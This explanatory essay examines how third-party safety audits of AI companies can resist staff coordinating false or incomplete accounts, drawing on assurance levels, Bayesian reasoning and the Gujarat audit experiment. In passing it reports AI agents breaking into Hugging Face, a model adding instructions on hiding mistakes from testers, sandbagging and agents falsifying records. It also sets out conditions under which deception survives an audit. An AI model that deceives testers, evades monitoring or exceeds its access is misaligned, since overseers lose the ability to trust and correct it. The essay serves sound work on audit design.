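# How third-party AI audits can resist coordinated misreporting

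## What an AI audit examines and what it takes on trust

In a third-party audit of an AI company, an outside person or organization checks the company's claims about the safety and security of its systems, using information the public cannot see. Accountants have long audited company books this way, and outside inspectors do similar work in aviation and food safety. AI auditing is new. Most audits are pilot projects, and auditors have no settled standard for how much evidence is enough.

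Auditors depend on the audited company for most of what they learn. Its employees explain how the company makes decisions, hand over documents and provide access to the model. In coordinated misreporting, two or more employees give an auditor false information, or withhold relevant information, under a common plan or instruction. This can lead even a careful auditor to a wrong conclusion. How vulnerable an audit is to coordinated misreporting depends on which facts the auditor checks and which the auditor accepts on the company's word.

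Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe in detail what such an audit should involve. They published their paper in January alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, behaviour its developer did not intend, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each kind, auditors would look at the models and the software around them, the company's computing hardware and what it runs there, and governance, meaning who decides what and how.

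### Company tests, outside benchmarks and audits

AI companies test their own models before release. Their staff can see everything, but their employer wants to ship the product. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone who can use the public product can run one without asking the developer. But outsiders see only what a customer sees. They cannot test a model that the company uses only internally or a version without its safety filters, and they cannot read the records of a release decision.

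METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, lists its model evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It marks its reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 "No company involvement", and its reports on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "Partnership". A partnership is not necessarily an audit, since it may cover a single model and nothing else about the company. Auditors are independent of the company but have some of an insider's access, and they use both to check what the company claims.

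### One audit from scope to report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR called it a pilot exercise, not an audit, but it had the main parts of an audit and so illustrates the steps.

An audit starts with an agreed scope, which determines much of what the auditor can find. METR examined the risk that arises when companies use AI agents internally and the agents pursue aims that nobody gave them. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A large developer has many models at any time, including saved versions from different stages of training, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness",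 in which auditors correctly find good controls on the flagship product but never look at a riskier system elsewhere. They also warn that a model's safety depends on filters, instructions and connected tools, all of which staff can change after the audit.

Auditors also depend on the company for access to its models. With black-box access, they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Gray-box access also lets them see some of the model's workings, and white-box access lets them inspect its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. In METR's exercise, each company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes on the way to an answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that the companies also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. A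 company's own staff are best placed to know which of its models is the most capable, so an assessor with no independent way to list the models has to rely on the company to identify it.

The auditors then gather evidence, which comes in five main kinds:

- Representations are formal statements by the company that something is true. Managers write and sign them.
- Documents include safety policies, internal risk assessments and minutes of release decisions. Employees wrote them, usually before the audit and for other purposes.
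- Logs are records that computers produce automatically, for instance of training runs or of changes to a system. The company stores them and, in most arrangements, picks out what the auditor receives.
- Interviews give the auditor an employee's account of how the work is done in practice, which may differ from the written policy.
- Tests of the model are the evidence that auditors produce themselves, though usually on a model that the company has connected for them.

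In practice, auditors have had little access to some of these. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the deeper pilots in January 2026. As far as they knew, auditors across those pilots had worked from black-box tests, some chains of thought, versions of models with fewer safeguards, limited internal documents, private company statements on specific points, and one staff interview.

An auditor's confidence in its own test results can also depend on what the company tells it. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to read the model's reasoning and judged it unlikely that GPT-5 was underperforming on purpose. METR also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

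METR concluded from the evidence that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. This finding is unwelcome for the four companies, and readers need to take less on trust than they would with a clean result, because companies have an obvious reason to play down the danger of their own agents and little reason to exaggerate it.

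The last step is the report. Brundage and colleagues propose that the board, relevant executives and in some cases regulators receive the full text, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed as fair. METR wrote a private report for each company and gave the participants approval over non-public evidence, according to a thread by METR reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR published the joint report on 19 May 2026 and stated in it that, except where noted, it had left out no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Readers can rely on that statement only for material that the companies showed METR.

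### Correctness, completeness and fraud

Auditors have two questions to ask about anything a company declares. The first is correctness, or whether the declaration is true. Suppose a company states that its staff tested whether a new model could help with cyberattacks and that the model scored below the danger threshold. An auditor can rerun a sample of the tests and compare the scores.

Completeness means that the company declared everything it should have. Suppose the same company lists two large training runs in the past six months. The auditor can confirm every detail of both and still know nothing about a third, because the records of the two declared runs contain no trace of it. To find the third run, the auditor needs evidence from another source, such as an employee who mentions it or a measurement showing more computing work than the declared runs explain. Brundage and colleagues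 think completeness is very difficult to establish for AI companies because small acts can matter a lot. An engineer can switch off a safety feature in a moment, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

A company can also mislead auditors through selective disclosure, in which every statement is true but the information is incomplete. For example, it might show them only its best-behaved systems, giving them a false picture of the whole.

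Financial auditors also distinguish error, an unintentional misstatement, from fraud, an intentional one. The distinction affects which audit methods work. If 5 percent of a large set of test logs contain mistakes, scattered at random, an auditor who draws 60 logs at random has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one mistake. But if staff know which logs are bad and remove them before the auditor draws, the auditor will find none, however large the sample. People who commit fraud choose what to hide and can take the auditor's method into account when they do.

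Brundage and colleagues, with the collapses of Enron and Wirecard in mind, note that financial audits have a weak record against deliberate fraud. Financial auditors promise only "reasonable" assurance, while much of the public believes that a clean audit rules fraud out. Brundage and colleagues conclude that designers of AI audits must either state openly which kinds of deception the audit does not cover, or combine unusually deep access and hard testing with strong penalties for misrepresentation.

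### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that choice explicit. Each level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves and what the auditors had to assume to reach it. They consider the cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
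| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with chains of thought; written representations; some internal information about that system; interviews with key staff | Capabilities that only sophisticated testing brings out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
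| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs; computing records; safety documents and decision records; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs or "shadow" systems; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception through compromised monitoring or collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
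| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware itself, several independently chosen audit teams and short-notice inspections | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The fourth column matters most for coordinated misreporting. AAL-1 auditors take the company's representations largely at face value, so a false account that managers have agreed on will usually pass unless a test of the model contradicts it.

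At AAL-2, auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather directly over months. They can catch negligence and selective reporting of favourable test results. But they still assume that the areas they sampled represent the rest and that the company is not actively deceiving them, so their report is much weaker evidence about a dishonest company than about a careless one.

AAL-3 auditors no longer assume good faith. They can examine anything, and someone other than the company pays them. Brundage and colleagues expect them to catch most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs if the records of computing work are good enough. The auditors still assume that at least one of them is honest and competent and that their monitoring works as intended, so insiders who corrupt the monitoring could defeat them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would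 not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 is the only level at which Brundage and colleagues design the audit against active deception from the start. They took the standard from arms control, where each side must expect the other to use any opening to cheat. AAL-4 auditors should be able to find selective disclosure, systems running with their safeguards removed, and even fairly small hidden training runs. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this level was infeasible.

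The paper calls all four levels preliminary sketches. Its entries on what auditors can and cannot detect are expert judgement, drawn largely from other industries, and nobody has tested them by planting deceptions in AI audits and counting how many the auditors find. The abstract of a later version keeps the four levels and still recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for all developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of those developers.

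AAL-1 is the level with a clear record of use. Brundage and colleagues count METR's October 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR then reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and part of another Anthropic risk report in May. Nobody appears to have graded the 2026 exercises on the scale. Judged by the table, METR's four-company exercise belongs at AAL-1 because of its one-month window and the kind of model access METR had. It went some way towards AAL-2 because METR also examined how whole companies use and monitor their agents. METR lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

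One technique from the AAL-4 list has also been tested in a small trial. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the trial, which AVERI reported in August 2026 and which used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models. Google's hardware produced an attestation, a signed cryptographic report of which software it was running, so that both parties could approve the code before AVERI's encrypted questions and Google's model weights were loaded. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers, and it gave Google the results in confidence. The trial covered one model and one set of safety questions, so it was much narrower than even an AAL-2 audit of a company.

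## What coordinated misreporting is and when it defeats an audit

Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them. They guard against ordinary mistakes by asking several people the same question and comparing the answers with each other and with the documents. Coordinated misreporting undermines that comparison because people who have agreed on a story give matching answers whether or not it is true.

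### The definition and its limits

Coordinated misreporting requires at least two people and a common plan or instruction, which can be as slight as one email from a manager. The people who follow the plan need not know that the account is false, but at least one person behind it must know, or the false account is an honest mistake. People withhold information when they keep it back and leave the auditor unaware that anything is missing. Withheld information is relevant if it could change the auditor's conclusion on a question within the agreed scope.

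Honest mistakes can do as much damage as deliberate misreporting. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists problems outside researchers have faced, including a Facebook algorithm that changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarization, and errors in shared data that undermined published academic work. Either could happen without a plan to mislead. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) argues that error and fraud are unusually hard to separate in AI because auditors often cannot trace how a system reached its output. An auditor may therefore be able to show that a statement was false long before anyone can show intent to deceive.

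One employee's lie also falls outside the definition. Suppose an engineer skips a test and tells the auditor she ran it. Her colleagues have no reason to back her up, and the job scheduler has no record of the run. Comparing sources works well here because the other sources are independent of her. If she persuades a colleague to confirm the test, the two of them are misreporting together.

Companies also withhold information openly. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI limited the report to thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning. METR paraphrased others and put the paraphrases in curly brackets, so readers can see where they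 have lost detail.

A company that refuses access outright gives the auditor a similar warning. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors treat an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company (an "adverse inference"), with arbitration for disputes. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that nuclear inspectors can likewise presume a violation when a state will not cooperate. Refusal becomes coordinated misreporting if staff agree on a false reason for it, such as that the records never existed.

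Some contracts specify how an auditor may report such a gap. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to admit Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

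A captured auditor softens its findings to keep a client or future access, even if the staff answered every question truthfully. Careful auditors can also face milder pressures. METR admits that, while drafting the Hugging Face report, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgment calls about wording and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. Unlike a captured auditor, METR disclosed the pressure, so readers can allow for it.

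Finally, the misleading behaviour may come from the model. A model may deliberately underperform on a test, for example to stay below a safety threshold, which researchers call sandbagging. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly added instructions for its future iterations on how to conceal mistakes from testers. AI agents can also falsify records. None of this is coordinated misreporting, since no employees agreed to it, and OpenAI itself disclosed GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour. If two employees knew that a model was sandbagging and agreed to present its scores as genuine, their conduct would meet the definition.

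### Three hard cases

Suppose a vice-president knows that a safety test failed but tells twenty staff before the audit that it passed. Five of them repeat this to the auditor and believe it. Only the vice-president lied, but this is still coordinated misreporting, because the five gave false information under a common instruction from someone who knew it was false. If the vice-president had misread the results, the same five interviews would be an honest error. Witnesses who believe what they say are especially hard for an auditor to deal with because they show no sign of lying. The auditor gains nothing by asking them whether the test passed, but asking how they know may reveal that none of them saw the result.

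Lawyers who narrow every answer are harder to classify. Company lawyers commonly tell staff to answer only the question asked, and for good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or preventing speculation. This general caution is not a plan to mislead. But suppose the auditor asks whether "the model" passed its security review. The lawyers know that the public version passed and that a more capable internal version did not, and they advise everyone to answer "yes". Each answer is defensible on its own, but the lawyers and staff have withheld a relevant fact under a common instruction, knowing what false belief the auditor will form. The case would be different if they warned the auditor that the answer covered only the public version.

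In the last case, a team never writes a risk down. If its members agreed to discuss the risk only aloud to keep it from auditors, they withheld information under a common plan, even if they agreed to this months before the audit. If they were merely busy or disorganized, the company has a record-keeping problem. Either way, the auditor finds no record of the risk. Interviews can sometimes distinguish the two, because a disorganized team has no reason to deny the risk when asked directly.

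The last two cases depend on what people knew and intended, which an auditor can rarely prove. But an auditor can report that an answer was incomplete or a file was empty without proving knowledge or intent.

### Why five matching answers can be worthless

People trust an account more when several witnesses give it. How much more they should trust it depends on whether the witnesses would have agreed even if it were false.

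Suppose an auditor thinks, before any interviews, that there is a 10 percent chance a company is hiding something. The auditor interviews five employees, and all five give "clean" answers, meaning answers that reveal no problem. If the company is hiding nothing, each employee has a 95 percent chance of giving a clean answer, because even honest people sometimes misremember or sound confused. If it is hiding something and each employee decides separately what to say, that chance is 50 percent. These figures are invented for illustration.

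Bayes' rule gives the updated probability. It takes the probability of reaching five clean answers by way of concealment and divides it by the probability of reaching them in any way at all:

P(hiding | 5 clean) = P(hiding) × P(5 clean | hiding) ÷ [P(hiding) × P(5 clean | hiding) + P(not hiding) × P(5 clean | not hiding)]

With independent answers, the chance of five clean ones is 0.5^5 = 0.031 if the company is hiding something and 0.95^5 = 0.774 if it is not. So:

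P(hiding | 5 clean) = (0.1 × 0.031) ÷ (0.1 × 0.031 + 0.9 × 0.774) ≈ 0.004

The interviews have cut the probability from 10 percent to about 0.4 percent. An auditor could reasonably move on.

Now suppose that a company with something to hide would rehearse its staff so well that all five would certainly give clean answers. The 0.031 becomes 1, and nothing else changes:

P(hiding | 5 clean) = (0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.774) ≈ 0.126

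The probability has gone up slightly, to about 12.6 percent, because honest employees give five clean answers only 77 percent of the time, while rehearsed ones always do. This increase depends on treating honest employees' answers as independent, but colleagues read the same documents and attend the same meetings, so their honest answers tend to match too. If those answers were either all clean or all unclean, with a 95 percent chance of being clean, the probability would be about 10.5 percent. On either assumption, the auditor has learned almost nothing from the five interviews about whether the answers were rehearsed.

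The auditor does not know whether a dishonest company would rehearse its staff. If there is a one-in-five chance that it would, the probability of five clean answers from a company that is hiding something is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.031 = 0.225. The updated probability of concealment is then about 3.1 percent, seven times the figure for independent witnesses. Interviewing more people does not help. With twenty clean answers instead of five, the probability rises to about 5.8 percent, because rehearsed employees would still all give clean answers, whereas twenty honest ones would do so only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20).

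### Five conditions for a successful deception

An agreed false account is most likely to survive an audit when five things are true together:

1. The company controls every evidence channel, meaning every route by which facts reach the auditor.
2. Few people know the truth.
3. Those people do better by keeping quiet than by speaking.
4. They can predict what the auditor will ask for, and when.
5. The hidden fact has left no trace outside the company.

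Whether coordinated misreporting defeats an audit depends most on who controls the auditor's channels of information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR said after the incident that independent investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts of what the agents did, interview staff, and search the training data, all of which they would have to do through the company.

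Multiple channels help only if they can fail separately. A shared dependency is a person, system or organization that several channels rely on, so that corrupting it corrupts them all. In the interview example, the script is the shared dependency. Or suppose one compliance manager chooses whom the auditor interviews, exports the logs and sets up the account for testing the model. The auditor may then collect dozens of pieces of evidence that all depend on that manager's honesty. This is why Brundage and colleagues want audit teams at AAL-4 to have no shared dependencies.

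Baker and colleagues apply the same thinking to agreements between rival states. They propose six largely independent layers of checks on computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Much of the hardware does not exist yet or has not been rigorously tested.

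The layers that rely on people also share weaknesses, so counting six layers overstates how independent they are. Baker and colleagues judge that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and that the success of interviews depends on how well the accomplices can lie undetected. A small, loyal and well-rehearsed group could defeat both, but its loyalty would not change a power meter's reading.

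Coordinated misreporting can backfire if the hidden fact comes out through a channel the company does not control. It is much harder to excuse the same falsehood from five people as faulty memory than it is from one, so their matching stories become evidence of a plan.

Coordinated misreporting is more likely to fail when more people know about it, because each of them could talk, slip up in an interview or refuse to take part. But if everyone involved is loyal, even a large group may keep the secret until the audit ends.

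Participants' loyalty to the group depends partly on what they gain by staying silent. Zweers and colleagues start from an older model of fraud, in which the conditions are pressure, opportunity and rationalization, and add technical opacity as a fourth. All four can be present at an AI company. A release deadline creates pressure, control over the records creates opportunity, a belief that rivals are less careful provides a rationalization, and the systems are hard for outsiders to understand. Employees may also fear for their jobs. If speaking up becomes safer or more rewarding than staying silent, each participant has a reason to do it and to worry that someone else will do it first.

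A recent dispute at OpenAI is relevant to that fear. In autumn 2026 the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni denies leaking intellectual property. OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, that its investigation found a breach beyond what their letter described, and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express'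 *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, staff who are unsure what they are allowed to disclose may tell auditors less. Each would be acting out of caution rather than as part of a plan, but this would make a plan easier to keep secret if one existed.

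Predictability helps people prepare for an audit, because they can script answers only to questions they expect and remove records in time only if they know the date. Suppose the auditor in the earlier example asks three of the five rehearsed employees an unscripted question, and each must decide alone what to say. The chance that a company with something to hide produces five clean answers falls from 1 to 0.5^3 = 0.125. Five clean answers would now lower the probability of concealment to about 1.8 percent, so the interviews are informative again.

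*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that random audits make stable coordination harder for colluding AI agents, because the agents are less certain what will be checked. The paper is about software, so it supports the reasoning but doesn't show how large the effect would be on a company's staff.

Whether a secret leaves a trace outside the company depends mostly on the kind of secret. A large training run uses electricity and thousands of chips, which other companies supply. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they acted on servers whose records OpenAI did not control. But a worrying test result that three people saw and never mentioned again may leave no trace outside the company. A trace helps only if the auditor can obtain it and connect it to something the company declared.

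### Can a large company keep such a secret?

A conspiracy to deceive an auditor looks hard to sustain if it needs hundreds of people to lie knowingly, because employees of AI companies often leak to journalists. The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* draws on internal emails in which two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring new models properly during testing. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* summarises an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, about models the two companies had not released.

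Most plans would not need hundreds of people. Companies practise compartmentalisation, giving each employee only the information the job requires, and they have legitimate reasons to do so, since a rival could profit from a stolen model design. The Wall Street Journal reports that when Anthropic offered METR "employee-like access" in 2026, it told staff to share information except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it said had a high risk of leaking. Anthropic announced that restriction openly. But compartmentalisation would also keep the informed group small if managers wanted to hide something. An engineer who prepares one dataset may not know what the finished model can do, and a spokesperson may know only the briefing. They can't leak a secret they never learned, and they can repeat a false account in good faith.

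Leaks that reach the press are also a poor guide to how many secrets companies keep, because nobody can count the secrets that never leaked. And a leak may come too late for the audit. The two OpenAI employees sent their warnings months before the agents went out of control, and the exchanges became public only afterwards. An auditor who had finished in the meantime without interviewing either employee could have missed the warnings. The article alleges poor security practice but does not claim that anyone misled an auditor. OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes security reports seriously.

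Compartmentalisation has limits as well. A few people can bury a test result or agree on a misleading answer, but they cannot build and run a data centre alone, and everyone who does part of the work becomes a possible source. Large physical activities are therefore harder to hide than decisions, doubts and unfavourable findings, which matter a great deal when an auditor is judging whether a company handles risk responsibly.

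### How much deliberate deception there has been

There appears to be no well-documented public case of an AI developer's staff agreeing to deceive a safety auditor. The nearest cases involve other alleged misconduct. Zweers and colleagues cite the chief executive of a company called Joonko, who faced wire and securities fraud charges for allegedly making false claims about its AI and its clients, but the charges did not concern a safety audit. In the dispute over the OpenAI dismissals, the company complains that staff mishandled sensitive information, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports no allegation that anyone gave METR a false account.

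The Hugging Face investigation offers some evidence that OpenAI cooperated. METR calls the company "very forthcoming". The investigators had planned to spend two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts because they had complained in a draft that their data was incomplete. A company trying to hide something would have had an easy excuse to stop earlier. But METR still relied on OpenAI for the transcripts, and it did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report on the incident.

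The lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often companies deceive auditors. Few audits have taken place, and most of them were at about AAL-1, where Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to miss any intentional concealment. Auditors working at that level would probably report no deception even if one or two companies had deceived them.

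## Who appoints and pays the auditor

A company can hide problems without deceiving its auditor if the auditor would rather not find them. Incentives much weaker than a bribe can lead auditors to overlook problems, and most of these incentives come from their ties to the company. An auditor may lack one tie but have another, so "independent" means little unless the reader knows which ties the auditor lacks.

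### Six kinds of tie

A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, a practice called auditor shopping. Auditors then profit from a reputation for leniency, even if nobody asks them to change a finding. A company can also influence which individuals do the work. When OpenAI admitted four outside assessors in November 2026, it kept the right, in many cases, to approve each team member, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI may have good security reasons, but the same right would let a company keep out the people most likely to ask awkward questions.

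Payment can bias an auditor through its source, its size or its conditions. A fee that depends on the result gives the auditor the most direct motive to overlook problems. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter in September 2026 that would rule out any such reward, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. A fee that is too low does less obvious harm, because an auditor who cannot afford to run the tests has to rely on what the company says.

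A company can also dismiss an auditor, decline to renew the contract, or offer less access next time. Less access is a threat even to auditors who take no money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor with an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" Auditors in a weak position accept worse terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but received four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

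An auditor can have more to lose from its other business with a company than from the audit fee. If an accounting firm earns $1 million a year from auditing a client and $20 million from advising it, a harsh audit puts $21 million a year at risk. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

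Shareholdings are a particular problem in AI because many people qualified to assess an AI company used to work for one. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often hold shares they cannot sell for some time. If an assessor holds $3 million of such shares and a damaging report would cut the company's value by 5 percent, publishing it would cost the assessor $150,000.

Finally, an auditor may hope to work for the company later. This hope can affect the auditor's judgement before anyone makes an offer, even if the company doesn't know about it. People who move from the company to the auditor may be reluctant to find fault with their old colleagues or their own past work. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend cooling-off periods in both directions.

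### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effect of cutting several of these ties at once comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. On paper, the safeguards are strict. The regulator recertifies audit teams every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that files false reports can lose its certificate.

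Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to measure how truthful the reports were and to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They assigned plants at random to a control group of 240, which went on choosing and paying its own auditors, and a treatment group of 233, for which they changed four things:

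- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough on average to cover the sampling and leave a modest profit. Control plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees, which was often less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not where they would happen.
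- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts all pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the gaps separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. A score of zero means the auditor's readings matched the back-checks, and a negative score means the auditor reported too little pollution.

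Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors or using the results to set their pay. This let the researchers compare treatment and control plants in the same season, which is more reliable than comparing the same plants before and after a change.

| Measure | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
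| Average gap between audit and back-check | −0.30 standard deviations | About −0.09 |
| Reported readings of airborne particles just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Control auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, which suggests that they were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but treatment auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

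In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of plants. These firms reported more pollution at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants that had hired them. So the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

Plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power over a small breach, but it did so in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control plants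 had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 percent of readings shrank the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

### Why the package matters

Each plant in the treatment group received the whole package of reforms, so the experiment cannot show how much any one part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. Without back-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee, or return some of it to the client, and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still gain from being lenient, despite the back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low could not afford to take samples.

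Two findings hint at the effects of individual parts of the package. Reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Auditors also became more accurate at control plants after a recent back-check, perhaps because they realized they might be checked there too. Neither change was randomized, so something else could explain these findings. The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence for the whole package than for central payment alone, the part that AI companies and their critics discuss most.

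The auditors in the experiment's control group held government certificates, faced limits on how long they could serve a client and risked losing their licence, yet they still filed false reports when the client chose and paid them. This suggests that similar safeguards would not be enough for AI audits if AI companies choose and pay their own auditors.

Other parts of the package would be harder to copy. A back-check works because a second team can take readings from the same chimney. In AI, a second evaluator could rerun a sample of capability tests on the same version of a model, but no instrument can measure whether managers ignored a warning. The second evaluator would also usually get the model from the same company. If staff gave both evaluators the same doctored version, their wrong results would match, and both would receive accuracy pay.

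Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered than the researchers could use. Andrew Freedman of the policy nonprofit Fathom told NPR that the world has only a few dozen AI evaluation organizations, which specialize in different risks. A fund could still assign them at random within a specialty, or at least keep the company from choosing its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it does in finance and would in AI. They also warn that their experiment lasted only two years, and that the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors if it had run longer.

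### Who pays for AI evaluation now

Most established evaluators are small nonprofits. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and model evaluations and relies on donations. In August 2026, it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC. This funding lets METR turn down a bad contract without going out of business.

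METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it has other ties to them. The companies give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products, and METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to keep relations cordial. According to NPR, METR has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its projects have close personal relationships with company employees. AFP reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Disclosure lets readers take such ties into account, but the ties can still affect an auditor's judgement.

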